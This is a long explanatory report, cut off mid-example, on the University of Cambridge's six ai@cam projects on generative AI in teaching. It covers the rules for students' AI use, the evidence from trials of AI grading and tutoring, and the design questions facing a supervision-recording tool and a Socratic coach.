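# Cambridge's six projects on AI in university teaching and learning

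## What Cambridge launched and why

On 29 October 2026 the University of Cambridge announced six projects on how university teaching and assessment should adapt to generative AI, software such as chatbots that produces text, code or images on request. The projects are in architecture, economics, genomic medicine, law, physics and psychology. Each runs for six months on a grant of up to £10,000. ai@cam, the University's mission on AI, funds them through a new programme called AI for Teaching and Learning.

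In October, ai@cam selected six proposals for funding. *Six Cambridge projects to explore how AI is changing teaching and learning* (ai@cam, 2026) describes the teams' plans. One team will build a tool, another will have students design buildings with and without AI, and a third will write a toolkit. There are no results yet, and the teams are not due to present any until early summer 2027. For now, evidence on whether methods like theirs work has to come from trials that other people ran elsewhere.

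ai@cam is about three years old and most of its work lies outside teaching. According to ai@cam's *Annual Report 2025-26*, it supported 29 projects that year: 15 on research problems such as dementia, crop disease and cultural heritage, eight on the University's own administration and six with local councils. One of its projects, OpRaise, did deal with university assessment. Deborah Talmi's team in the Department of Psychology compared AI with human markers and found the two broadly comparable, except that the AI gave fewer very high and very low marks. The new programme makes teaching a subject in its own right, though on a modest scale. Six grants at the ceiling come to £60,000, and the council projects received £25,000 each.

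### How Cambridge teaches

Cambridge is a collegiate university, so every undergraduate belongs to both the University and a College. The University, through its faculties and departments, decides what a course contains, runs the lectures and practicals, sets and marks the examinations, and awards the degree. The Colleges admit the students, usually house them, and organise or oversee their small-group teaching. There are 31 Colleges, 29 of which take undergraduates, according to the University's information for applicants. A degree course, with its examinations, is called a Tripos, so an engineering student takes the Engineering Tripos.

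Small-group teaching sets the system apart. A lecture may have several hundred students and a class between 10 and 30, but a supervision usually has one to three students with a supervisor and lasts about an hour. According to the University of Cambridge's *Supervisions and modes of assessment at Cambridge*, students prepare work such as an essay, a set of problems or some reading, then go over it with the supervisor and get comments. Each student's Director of Studies, the College's academic lead for that subject, organises the supervisions, and the supervisor changes as the topics change.

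The essay or problem sheet that a student takes to a supervision earns no marks. Teachers call such work, which is meant for practice and feedback, formative. Work that counts towards the degree, such as an examination or dissertation, is summative. The distinction matters when a chatbot can write the essay. A student who submits a chatbot's essay for a supervision gains no marks and then has to discuss it for an hour with a supervisor who knows the subject and can often tell quickly whether the student understands it. But a student who relies on chatbots all year misses much of the practice that the supervision system exists to provide.

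The division of labour also affects how a new teaching method could spread. A faculty can change an examination by changing its rules, but supervisions depend on Colleges, Directors of Studies and many individual supervisors, who would probably have to be persuaded to adopt a better way of running them. This may be why ai@cam put so much weight on results that colleagues elsewhere in the University could use.

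### The call for proposals

ai@cam opened the competition in July 2026 with ai@cam's *Cambridge educators invited to shape the future of teaching and learning* (2026). Academics, Directors of Studies, supervisors and examiners could all apply, and so could the education managers and administrators who help to design courses. The deadline was 24 September. Applicants wrote a proposal of no more than two A4 pages saying what problem they wanted to tackle, what they would develop and test, and what they hoped to learn from it.

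ai@cam's *AI for Teaching and Learning* sets out the full terms. A team may spend its grant on software subscriptions, on development, or on gathering the views of students and staff and evaluating the results. ai@cam planned an opening workshop for November 2026, another workshop during the projects, and a closing showcase in May or June 2027. Undergraduate teaching takes up only part of those six months, because the University teaches undergraduates in three eight-week terms separated by vacations. A team that begins in November has the last weeks of the autumn term, the eight weeks of the term that starts in January, and whatever it can use of the summer term, when students also sit examinations.

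Machine learning engineers at the University's Accelerate Programme provide technical help through the AI Clinic, which usually serves scientists stuck on a software problem. Accelerate Programme's *AI Clinic slots* (2026) lists data collection, privacy controls, running models on the cloud and publishing them among the areas covered. This help is useful to a team building a tool, but less obviously so to one that needs to measure whether its students learned anything. £10,000 does not buy much of a programmer's time, and ai@cam told applicants who expected a lot of development work to plan how they would find that help.

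ai@cam published five criteria for judging the proposals:

- how important the question is to teaching and learning at Cambridge;
- the quality of the proposed way of investigating it;
- attention to risks, including academic integrity, fairness between students, data protection and the relationship with students;
- whether the team can deliver the work in six months;
- how useful the resulting insight is likely to be to other colleagues.

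A general rule applies to all of these. ai@cam says a strong proposal starts with a question about teaching or learning "rather than with a particular AI tool". This is good advice because AI products change every few months. A team that set out to test one chatbot might well find that its maker had replaced it by the time of the showcase, while a question about how students learn to weigh evidence will stay relevant for longer. Teams can still build tools, and some of the winning teams will, but the tools have to help answer the question.

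Each project must also make a concrete change in a course, a supervision or some other teaching practice, and produce something that others can use or learn from, such as a redesigned part of a course, practical guidance, or evidence about how an approach worked. ai@cam asked teams to share what failed as well. The criteria don't require a comparison group of students who do equivalent work without the approach being tested.

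### The six projects

| Subject | Leader | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Michal Gath-Morad, Department of Architecture | Does generative AI make students more creative, or do they settle too soon on familiar designs? |
| Psychology | Matthew Weatherhead, Department of Psychology | Does practice with an AI coach that asks questions improve students' ability to judge unfamiliar research on their own? |
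| Physics | Will Handley and Toby Lovick, Institute of Astronomy | Can AI help supervisors prepare and give feedback while students still reason for themselves? |
| Law | Antoinette Nestor, Girton College | Can mock supervisions strengthen students' ability to check AI-generated legal research and defend their conclusions? |
| Economics | | |
| Genomic medicine | | |

The psychology and physics teams will build software, the law project will produce teaching materials, and the architecture project comes closest to a laboratory experiment. The physics team treats AI mainly as an aid to the teacher, while in the law project AI supplies the flawed material that students practise on. The architecture team will study whether AI is good for students at all, and ai@cam allows for either answer. Other teams will look at how to assess programming skills and how students can remain responsible for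 decisions they make with AI's help.

### What students may do with AI

The teams are working under rules that already let students make "appropriate use" of AI in personal study, research and formative work, as set out in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Under the same rules, a student who presents AI-generated content as their own in a summative assessment without acknowledging it commits academic misconduct, unless the instructions for that assessment explicitly say otherwise.

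Cambridge has no single detailed policy on appropriate AI use. The University of Cambridge's *AI Policy Framework* explains that subjects and teaching styles vary so much that one policy could hardly represent them all. The University instead offers a template from which Triposes, departments, faculties and Colleges write their own rules. The University's *Using Generative AI* advises students to check local rules first and warns that these tools are not an effective replacement for developing skills or understanding in a subject. Examiners may use AI to help shape their own comments, but the University's *Generative AI and Education* bars them from uploading a student's work to such a tool.

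The Colleges have had a common position on AI in supervisions since the Senior Tutors' Committee's *Undergraduate supervisor guidance on the use of AI* of February 2024. Senior Tutors are the College officers responsible for students' academic progress and welfare. Their committee told supervisors not to prohibit AI in supervision work but to require students to state clearly when they had used it. It also advised against relying on software that claims to detect AI writing, because it is often unreliable and sometimes flags honest work. Selwyn College's *Plagiarism, generative AI and academic misconduct* describes the position on prohibition and disclosure as the collective approach of the Colleges.

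The newest element is a 2026 request to the Triposes for guidance on AI. By October 2024 the General Board, the University's central body for academic policy, had asked Faculty Boards for local rules on AI in examinations and assessment (Department of Computer Science and Technology, 2024). According to ai@cam, the Board's Education Committee has now asked every Tripos for clear guidance for students, including what is expected of them in formative and supervision work. This work is unmarked, and students do much of their learning in it. The Committee wanted the guidance before the start of the next academic year, which means October 2026 because the ai@cam document dates from that summer.

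Engineering's policy for 2026–27 is one example of such guidance. Its Faculty Board approved the University of Cambridge's *Use of Generative AI Policy* (2026) in June. In summative work, students must declare every use of AI unless the instructions say otherwise. They must not generate text for submission unless they start from their own writing, or use AI to produce their references. A long appendix covers particular uses. For instance, students may use AI to summarise their notes or explain a concept, but whether they may use it to generate code depends on the assignment.

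Two provisions in the Engineering policy apply even when there is no sign of misconduct. Students should expect to explain everything they submit, and if they can't, the department will infer that they have not learned what the exercise was meant to teach and will mark them down. The Faculty Board also requires honesty about AI use but does not treat it as enough, so a student who declares every use, follows the rules and submits a correct answer can still get a poor mark if the work does not show what the student can do.

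For unmarked work, the same policy only advises students against using AI to complete examples sheets, the sets of problems that engineering students prepare for supervisions. It does so because solving problems, and at first failing to solve them, is an important way for students to find and get past the ideas that are blocking them. A student who generates the answers learns little, like one who copies out a crib. Nobody can really enforce this advice, since the Colleges tell supervisors not to ban AI and detection software is unreliable. Whether students do the practice depends on their own judgement and on how their supervisors teach.

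### Doing well with AI and doing well without it

The advice on examples sheets is based on a distinction between assisted performance and unaided skill, which matters for all six projects. Assisted performance is how well a student does a task with AI available, and unaided skill is how well the same student does a comparable task without it. The two may often rise together, but they can also move in opposite directions.

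Take a driver who has lived in a town for ten years and knows its streets. She buys a satnav, and her journeys get quicker because it routes her around traffic jams she couldn't have known about. A year later the battery dies on the way to the hospital, and she is unsure which way to turn at a junction she used to take without thinking. Her knowledge of the town has got worse because she stopped relying on that knowledge, but anyone who timed only her journeys with the satnav on would have seen a year of steady improvement.

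A student's problem sheets could get better all year without the student gaining much skill, because a tool that takes over the work also takes away the practice that builds skill. But a student who attempts a problem before asking for a hint may learn faster than one with no help, just as a driver who studies a route on a screen and then drives it from memory may learn the town faster than one with no map. When the help arrives and what the student still has to do afterwards probably matter more than whether the student uses AI.

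Measuring only assisted performance can also mislead, because the software improves. A student who learns nothing between November and May may still hand in better work in May because the chatbot is better by then.

Some Cambridge teachers had run into versions of this before the programme began. At the *Cambridge AI in Teaching Forum* in September 2025, Jon Bonsor-Matthews, who teaches computing to engineers, described a course in the programming language Python. The AI in the course's online notebook was offering students finished code before they had tried for themselves, and the course moved to different software. Becky Dell and Matt Osman had been more permissive in a new third-year geography course, where they encouraged students to use AI to fix problems in their code. They spoke about how students' reliance on it changed over the year, and about the balance between practical skills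 and self-sufficiency. These teachers' accounts of their own courses show that the worry arises in practice, but they don't establish how large the effect is, because they include no measurement of what students could do unaided.

This worry is pressing at Cambridge because students may use AI in their supervision work from October onwards, but their marks come from assessments with stricter rules. In 2024, the Senior Tutors' Committee warned that extensive use of AI could leave students "unprepared for formal assessments".

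### The reasons ai@cam gives

Neil Lawrence, who chairs ai@cam, justified the programme mainly by how much educators do not yet know. In ai@cam's October announcement, he said that students can now do things with AI that they could not do before, and that educators still have "a great deal to learn" about the consequences. He wants universities to understand how the tools affect knowledge, expertise and independent judgement, and where they can make teaching more effective. The first question is about unaided skill, though Lawrence does not use the term. The tools could make teaching more effective even if the answer to that question is discouraging. For example, a tool might save supervisors hours of preparation without improving what their students can do alone.

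Jessica Montgomery, ai@cam's director, said the projects let Cambridge's teachers try different approaches in practice and share what they learn. She emphasised that the findings should help the University make better-informed choices about AI in teaching. She had sounded more hopeful when the call opened in July, telling ai@cam's readers that AI "creates real opportunities to improve education". She also said she wanted to back the people who understand teaching at Cambridge. This fits the design of the programme, which gives small sums to people who already teach and asks them to change something in their own practice. An obvious drawback is that enthusiasts will often be testing their own ideas.

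Interest in the question extends beyond ai@cam. The Centre for Teaching & Learning's *Annual Meeting 2026 UG Agenda* (2026) shows that Cambridge's annual meeting on undergraduate education focused on generative AI and students' learning that year, with the Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Education and a student union officer on the opening panel. The University has had to make rules before the six teams report. The Education Committee wanted guidance from every Tripos by the start of the 2026–27 year, but the teams will not present their findings until the showcase in the last weeks of that year. ai@cam told applicants that the programme does not replace the work on guidance and can only help to inform it later. The guidance for 2027–28 is the first that could draw on the showcase.

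## Using AI to prepare and follow up small-group teaching

Will Handley and Toby Lovick of the Institute of Astronomy lead the project on supervisions. Their team will develop a Cambridge-hosted system that can record the discussion and the whiteboard, help supervisors find difficulties in submitted work, and let students revisit explanations afterwards. Around 20 supervisors across the physical sciences will pilot it. According to ai@cam, the team will examine the system's effect on teaching, as well as privacy, accuracy and student consent.

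ai@cam has described what the system will do rather than how it will work. But any system with these functions has to read students' work before the session, record during it and produce something useful after it, and each step can go wrong in its own way.

### Reading the problem sheets

A supervisor who sets six problems to three students has 18 handwritten solutions to read before the students arrive. An AI system would transcribe photographs or scans of the pages, compare each solution with a model answer or mark scheme, and list the steps that look wrong. The supervisor might learn that two of the three students dropped the same minus sign, or that nobody finished question four, and plan the hour around that. Some university teachers already use AI in a similar way. For *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026)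 interviewed 25 instructors whose students had used AI tools, and about four said they read the chat logs to see where students were struggling.

The first problem is that AI can misread students' handwriting. For *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,334 handwritten homework solutions from 29 students on an American university course in circuit analysis, which uses much of the same mathematics as physics. Experts transcribed 513 of the solutions almost word for word, for comparison with the AI's transcriptions. The best of six models, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3, misread something in 37.6% of these solutions, and each of the others did so in more than half. Typical errors were omitting a minus sign or reading a zero as a letter.

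Only 7.6% of Gemini 3's misreadings changed the grading, mostly because the mark scheme didn't depend on the misread part. This is less reassuring for a supervisor than for an examiner, because a supervisor also wants to know how the student was thinking.

Giving the AI marker the experts' transcriptions barely improved its agreement with them on exact deductions, which Sun and colleagues found rose from 74.3% to 74.5%. A graduate teaching assistant reached 81.3%. The AI did better than the assistant at the simpler task of judging whether a solution contained any mistake, by 87.9% to 83.6%. This suggests that AI is more useful for showing a supervisor which solutions contain mistakes than for explaining what the mistakes are.

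Misreading can also hide a student's mistake. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' grading with that of the course instructors on 600 solutions from two university courses. The best model agreed with the instructors on 95% of mark-scheme items, and misreading caused 87% of its errors. Cases where it ticked an item that the instructors had left blank were two and a half times as common as the reverse. In one case the photograph was sideways, and the model's transcription contained a correct answer that the student had not written.

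One possible reason is that the models tend to assume the work is right, as *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) suggests. In an example from that paper, a model was asked how many squares a pupil had drawn. It answered nine, the number in a correct solution, but the pupil had drawn twelve.

If the tool marks a correct step as wrong, the supervisor sees the mistake as soon as they look at the original page. But if it misses a student's error, no flag appears, so the supervisor finds out only by reading the page anyway or by noticing in the session that the student is confused.

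Students may also use a valid but unusual method. Suppose a problem asks how fast a block is moving after it slides from rest down a frictionless slope of height *h*. The model answer works out the forces, then the acceleration, then the speed. A student who instead equates the potential energy lost with the kinetic energy gained gets the same result, √(2*gh*), in two lines. A tool that looks for the steps in the model answer will find most of them missing. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) points out that physics problems often have several legitimate solutions, and that it usually takes a person to follow an unexpected one.

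Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, saw this happen in a proof-based computer science course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an AI system marked each of 30 submissions. The two humans agreed on the quality of the solution 87% of the time, while the AI agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time. On the last of five linked parts, the humans agreed on 93% of submissions and the AI agreed with either of them on only 33%. The AI sometimes marked students down for taking a different approach from the instructor's, or for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. The system ran on o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

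Newer models do better. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 handwritten physics submissions, including a university quantum mechanics exam. In the final Physics Olympiad selection, the AI's marks led to the same five-student team as the official marks. Like earlier models, GPT-5.5 still had difficulty giving exact partial credit, especially in experimental work, and they recommend using AI as a second reader under an examiner's control.

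The same arrangement would suit supervisions. Supervisors who read the whole sheet before looking at the flags form their own view, and the flags may then show them something they missed, but this saves no time. Reading only the flagged steps saves a good deal of time, but supervisors who do this will miss any errors the tool missed. The pilot will have to find out which method supervisors use, because advice to check everything is hard to follow late at night.

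### How many flags to believe

A tool that classifies most steps correctly can still direct a supervisor to many steps that contain no error. As an invented example, suppose a student's sheet has 30 steps, of which 4 contain errors, and a tool flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of sound ones. On average it flags 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 wrong steps and 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 sound ones. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies 89% of steps correctly, but 2.6 of its 5.8 flags, or 45%, are on sound steps, and it misses an average of 0.8 errors per sheet.

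The share of misleading flags depends heavily on how many errors there are to find:

| Sheet of 30 steps | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong steps | 9.6 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 4 wrong steps | 3.2 | 2.6 | 45% |
| 1 wrong step | 0.8 | 2.9 | 78% |
| 4 wrong steps, tool flags only 2% of sound steps | 3.2 | 0.5 | 14% |

A flag is much more likely to be false on a strong student's sheet than on a weak one's, although it looks the same. A supervisor whose students are mostly doing well would find most of the flags false and might start to ignore them all. The supervisor might also believe a false flag and tell a student that correct work is wrong. A student without the confidence to argue may then unlearn something true.

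The last row shows that cutting false flags helps a lot. One way to do this is to have an AI recheck the solutions that lost marks, as Sun and colleagues did, using a list of misreadings they had seen before. Their system sent uncertain cases to a teaching assistant. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reading, only 3.3% of solutions went to the assistant, and agreement with the experts on exact deductions rose from 69.9% to 74.4%. A supervision tool could do something similar by showing each flag beside the original handwriting and indicating whether the work looks wrong or is hard to read.

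### Recording the session and writing it up

During the session, the AI transcribes speech, identifies who is speaking and saves images of the whiteboard. The supervisor must make sure everyone has agreed to the recording, and switch it off if a student starts explaining that they missed the work because they were ill.

Spoken physics is hard to transcribe. The Greek letter ν, which stands for frequency, sounds like "new", and "this cancels with that" is unclear without the board. Transcription software can also drop the "not" from "that's not conserved here", or attribute a student's wrong suggestion to the supervisor. These errors go unnoticed at the time because people don't read the transcript while they are talking.

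An accurate transcript can also mislead if the important part of the session was not spoken. Demszky, Hicke and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning*, studied recorded online tutoring in which learners saw how much of the talking their group had done. One learner complained that the figure was sometimes about 1% even though the group had been busy typing in the chat. A transcript would also miss a physics student silently working through a derivation at the whiteboard for ten minutes.

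After the session, the AI can draft notes from the transcript and the board images and link each explanation to the moment in the recording when the supervisor gave it. Students may well trust these notes more than their own, so the supervisor needs to read them before they go out. Suppose a supervisor says that kinetic energy is conserved in a collision if the collision is elastic, and the draft leaves out the condition. The sentence still reads well, so a student who learns it might not notice the mistake until the June examination.

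A supervisor with six groups a week who spends ten minutes checking each set of notes has an extra hour of work, which could use up the time the tool saved during preparation. A quicker option is to keep only two or three explanations per session, which the supervisor picks and checks. Students then write their own account of the rest, which is useful practice.

### Consent, storage and deletion

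An audio recording of an identifiable student and a problem sheet with a student's name on it are both personal data under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. An organisation needs a legal ground for handling such data. Consent is one, but it counts only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose and with enough information, and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which has regulated data protection in the UK, advises public authorities and others with power over people to avoid relying on consent unless they can show that it was freely given. This advice is relevant to supervisions because a university is a public authority and a supervisor usually writes reports on the students.

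The University could rely on a legal ground other than consent, such as its public task of teaching. It would still have to tell students what it was doing, and students could object. But students might still be uncomfortable, and ai@cam has made consent one of the project's questions.

Earlier studies handled consent in different ways. Students in Sun and colleagues' study signed forms allowing researchers to use their homework and grades. In the trial by Demszky and colleagues, tutors and learners agreed to recording through the platform's terms of use, so a learner who objected would presumably have had to find another tutoring service. Cambridge students can't switch to another supervision system, so terms of use are a poor model for consent in the pilot.

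Refusing to be recorded is particularly difficult in a small group, because one refusal stops the recording for everyone and, if the supervisor asks aloud, everyone knows who refused. Someone other than the supervisor could ask each student privately before term and tell the supervisor only "record" or "don't record". That works fairly well for three students. With two, a student who agreed can work out who didn't, and with one, the supervisor knows who refused. The simplest protection is not to record by default, so that an unrecorded session needs no explanation.

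The team should expect many unrecorded groups, even if few students refuse. If each student has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all three members of a group will agree only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The pilot should still give students in unrecorded groups something useful, such as written notes from the supervisor. Otherwise they would lose out by refusing, which would put pressure on them to consent. Supervisors need a choice as well. Many are doctoral students, and they may reasonably worry about who will listen to a recording of a session that went badly.

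A system hosted in Cambridge can keep its recordings there and still send text or images to an outside company's model for analysis. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, describe how an American tool that suggests replies to tutors in a text chat removed names and passed on only the last few messages of each conversation. In early tests with 5 to 10 messages, tutors preferred the results they got with more context, so protecting privacy somewhat reduced quality. The researchers also warn that people can reveal their identity through anecdotes and contact details, and that adding speech and vision raises similar concerns. The University already bars examiners from uploading students' work to generative AI tools, so supervisors will want to know where a scanned problem sheet goes.

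The team then has to write down who can open a recording and for what purpose. The students who were there and their supervisor should obviously have access. It is much more doubtful whether a Director of Studies should be able to use a recording to decide if a student is working hard enough, and more doubtful still whether it should be used to investigate misconduct. If students think either use is possible, they will behave with that in mind. The University and the Colleges are separate legal bodies and both are involved in supervisions, so they also need to settle which of them is responsible for the data.

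The law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. For audio this might mean a few days, until the supervisor has checked the notes. The notes could be kept until the examinations are over. Deletion is harder when one student changes their mind about being recorded, because removing one voice from a three-way conversation makes the rest almost meaningless, while deleting everything removes material that the other two were relying on. Short storage periods and keeping the explanations separate from the discussion make this problem rarer. The data also has to be deleted from transcripts, AI summaries and backups. UK law requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and a system that records students and analyses them with new technology very probably needs one.

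### Being wrong on the record

Students in a supervision are expected to make mistakes, because mistakes show the supervisor what they have misunderstood. A student who can do the algebra may still think, for example, that a heavier satellite must orbit more slowly. If students know that a machine is recording what they say, some will wait to speak until they are sure, and the supervision will lose much of its value.

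The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Demszky and colleagues studied a platform that recorded every session, including those in the control group, so their trial can't show whether recording made learners quieter. Young people are used to recorded lectures and video calls, and many may forget about the microphone within a few minutes. But those who don't are likely to be the least confident, and an average across all students could hide the effect on them.

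Recordings also help students, because it is hard to follow a difficult explanation while writing it down. A student who got lost at the third line can replay it the next day instead of waiting a week to ask. This probably helps most with long derivations, and helps students who are working in a second language or have a disability that makes note-taking difficult. It helps less when the supervisor spent the hour asking questions, because students learn little from hearing their own hesitant answers again.

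Students take risks during the discussion, but they usually want to replay the supervisor's explanation. So a supervisor could leave the recorder off while students work through their ideas, then switch it on for five minutes to explain the point they found difficult. AI could then no longer analyse the whole conversation, and the recording would still pick up some student voices. But students could replay most of what they want to hear again, and most of their reason to stay quiet would be gone. The team could compare this version with full recording and ask students, anonymously, whether they had held anything back.

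### Trials of AI support for human tutors

So far, AI support has changed what tutors do more reliably than what their students can later do alone. One example is Wang and colleagues' spring 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which they describe as the first randomised trial of AI-supported live tutoring. A tutor who was unsure how to respond to a pupil's mistake could press a button, get three suggested replies, and edit, replace or ignore them. The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors, who taught mathematics to 1,013 American primary and middle school pupils over about seven weeks.

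Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. For pupils of the tutors rated lowest beforehand, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking and less often gave generic praise. There was no statistically significant gain on the end-of-year mathematics test, but the trial would have had difficulty detecting one because most pupils moved between tutors with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues think experienced teachers may benefit less. Cambridge supervisors know far more physics than these tutors needed, but some are quite new to teaching.

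*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial from the same year that gave the AI a larger role. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The AI drafted every message in a mathematics chat, and an expert tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and later found five factual errors among them. They most often edited a draft because the AI kept asking questions after the pupil had had enough.

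Pupils in these supervised sessions answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for pupils who had a human tutor alone. The difference is 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4), so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Google also built the model it was testing. The low error rate is encouraging, but the AI worked from typed messages and a description of the likely misconception, which is much easier than working from a photograph of a second-year student's attempt at quantum mechanics.

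Two trials at American universities looked at comments on written work, which is closer to what a supervisor does before a session. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, randomly assigned 354 economics students to get comments from teaching assistants working either alone or with AI suggestions. The software left the final comment box empty, so the teaching assistants had to choose or write every comment. Students in the AI group revised their essays better by half a standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the class to the 70th percentile. The two groups did equally well on a test taken after the revision. Students revised with the comments in front of them, so the test result is closer to a measure of their unaided skill.

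The other trial was of optional feedback. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) gave 11 teaching assistants on a machine learning course AI-drafted feedback for a random selection of answers from 88 students. The drafts raised the share of answers that got feedback by 10.8 percentage points, and students rated the comments as no less useful. The assistants spent about ten seconds longer per answer, because they wrote comments that they would otherwise have skipped. If the same thing happens at Cambridge, supervisors will give more feedback and work slightly longer. This may be good for students, but busy supervisors will expect the tool to save them time.

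The trial by Demszky and colleagues comes closest to the recording half of the Cambridge project, because its AI analysed recordings of small groups. In spring 2024, 1,030 volunteers, mostly high school students themselves, taught mathematics online to groups of up to ten. A third of the tutor places were in a control group without feedback. The rest got automated feedback after most sessions, including the tutor's share of the talking, excerpts from the transcript and suggestions for next time. One suggestion was to ask "what questions do you have?" instead of "any questions?", and several tutors remembered adopting it.

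Tutors who got feedback drew out learners' ideas 8% more often, and their learners explained their reasoning 15% more often, or about one extra time every four hours. Tutors still did more than 90% of the talking, and practice test scores did not change. The platform interviewed 17 tutors, and 13 of them had never acted on the moments from their own transcripts, so a supervision tool might work better if it offered one specific suggestion instead of a set of clips.

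Ten of those tutors said the hardest part was getting learners to respond at all. A supervisor sitting across the table from two students can do this much more easily, and can also see things a transcript doesn't show, such as a student who has stopped writing. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, offer some evidence that such human attention matters. They studied the reverse arrangement, in which 635 American pupils practised with AI software alone in the autumn and had human tutors as well from the spring. Growth on a standardised mathematics test was 61% higher after the tutors joined, although the study compared two periods of the school year and did not assign pupils at random.

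## Coaching students to read scientific papers

In the psychology project, students will use the AI directly rather than through a supervisor. Matthew Weatherhead, a PhD student in the Cambridge Baby Lab, leads the team, which will build a Socratic coach. Instead of giving answers, the coach will ask students about a paper's methods, evidence and interpretation, and they will explain their reasoning and refine it as they go.

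Students can now easily get into the habit of pasting a paper into a chatbot for a clear summary instead of reading it. The summary will probably give the researchers' conclusion correctly, but the student gets no practice in deciding whether to believe it. The project responds to this habit, and ai@cam says the team wants to establish whether practice with the coach helps students evaluate unfamiliar research independently.

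### What the comparison isolates

Some students will use the coach, while a comparison group does equivalent structured exercises without adaptive AI feedback, which is feedback that depends on what the student has just written. A worksheet can include a question about what else differed between two groups, but it can't respond to a vague answer or a misreading of the question. If both groups otherwise do the same work, any difference in their later results should come from the adaptive feedback.

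A comparison with students who did no exercise would be much less informative. The coached students would have spent extra hours reading papers, thought about well-chosen questions and put their answers into words. Any of these could make them better readers without AI, so a good result would mainly show that practice helps.

Older tutoring software has a similar problem. AutoTutor, a program that holds typed conversations with learners, has produced average gains of about 0.8 standard deviations, according to *Advances from the Office of Naval Research STEM Grand Challenge*. That is a very large effect, but it was measured against students who spent the same time reading textbook material, so it combines the benefit of answering questions with the benefit of having a program respond to the answers.

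Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, analysed results from 770 pupils at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month programming course. All the pupils had the same materials and chatbot. For a random half, software chose each practice problem to suit the pupil, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. This is much smaller than AutoTutor's figure, but it isolates the effect of adapting the sequence much more cleanly.

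The value of the Cambridge comparison will depend on what the exercises contain, and ai@cam's description doesn't specify whether they include feedback. If they don't, better results in the coached group could just mean that feedback helps. A stricter comparison would give the exercise group the same papers and opening questions as the coached group, then show them a fixed model answer after they had written their own. The team should also record how long each group works, because students may spend longer with a coach that keeps asking questions.

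### How a coach chooses its questions

A developer can make a Socratic coach by writing instructions for an ordinary language model. *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education* describes one called EduBot, which students used in four university courses. Its instructions were to begin by asking what the student already knew or had tried, and not to give the final answer to a problem on the first request. Antonio Mele and Ronny Razin built a stricter tutor for economics students, which refuses to give final answers, according to LSE's *AI and Education Fellow*. Students can get round EduBot's rule by asking twice, but a tutor that always withholds the final answer may leave them stuck.

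The coach also needs the paper's text. EduBot searched the course materials for relevant passages and displayed the passage it had used, so students could check it. For a single article, putting the whole text into the model's instructions is simpler. *An LLM-backed "socratic tutor" to replace reading responses* (2026) describes how Noah Goodman and a co-instructor did this for an introductory Stanford course with up to 250 students. The co-instructor would not use a current model as this kind of tutor without a base article, because it might make things up.

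Choosing the next question requires some account of what a good reader would notice. A teacher can provide this by listing the important points in each paper and where the evidence for each appears. After every reply, the model checks which points the student has explained, then either continues with the current one or moves on. Without such a list, the model has to identify the paper's flaws unaided, and it may overlook the main one or invent one. Chung and colleagues' software adapted in a more elaborate way, estimating each pupil's mastery from signals such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of the pupil's chats, then picking one of four difficulty levels for the next problem.

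The coach's first hints should give away as little as possible. It might narrow the question, then point to a section of the paper, and explain the problem only if the student is still stuck. Even a cautious coach can give away the answer piece by piece. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a pupil using a chatbot had to write code to tell whether a number is odd. The pupil said they had no idea, and the chatbot gave a hint about remainders. When the pupil guessed that an "if" statement might help, the chatbot confirmed it. The chatbot then declined to give the answer, but its replies had already supplied most of it.

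The Stanford tutor stops after three to five exchanges. It then tells students who seem to understand the reading to download the transcript and hand it in to a teaching assistant, and tells the others to start again. In the midterm evaluation, 61% of students who gave a rating preferred the tutor to writing a traditional response to the reading, and 17% thought it was worse. One student complained that it would pass anyone who was "detailed enough by spitting back the article". A coach can also go on too long, as the AI in the British mathematics trial sometimes did.

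### One paper, three conversations

Suppose a paper reports a study of music and memory. Twenty students who signed up for a 9 a.m. session learned a list of words in silence, and twenty who signed up for a 4 p.m. session learned it with music playing. The silent group remembered 12 words on average and the music group 9. The researchers conclude that music harms memory. But the comparison is confounded, which means something besides music differed between the groups and could explain the result.

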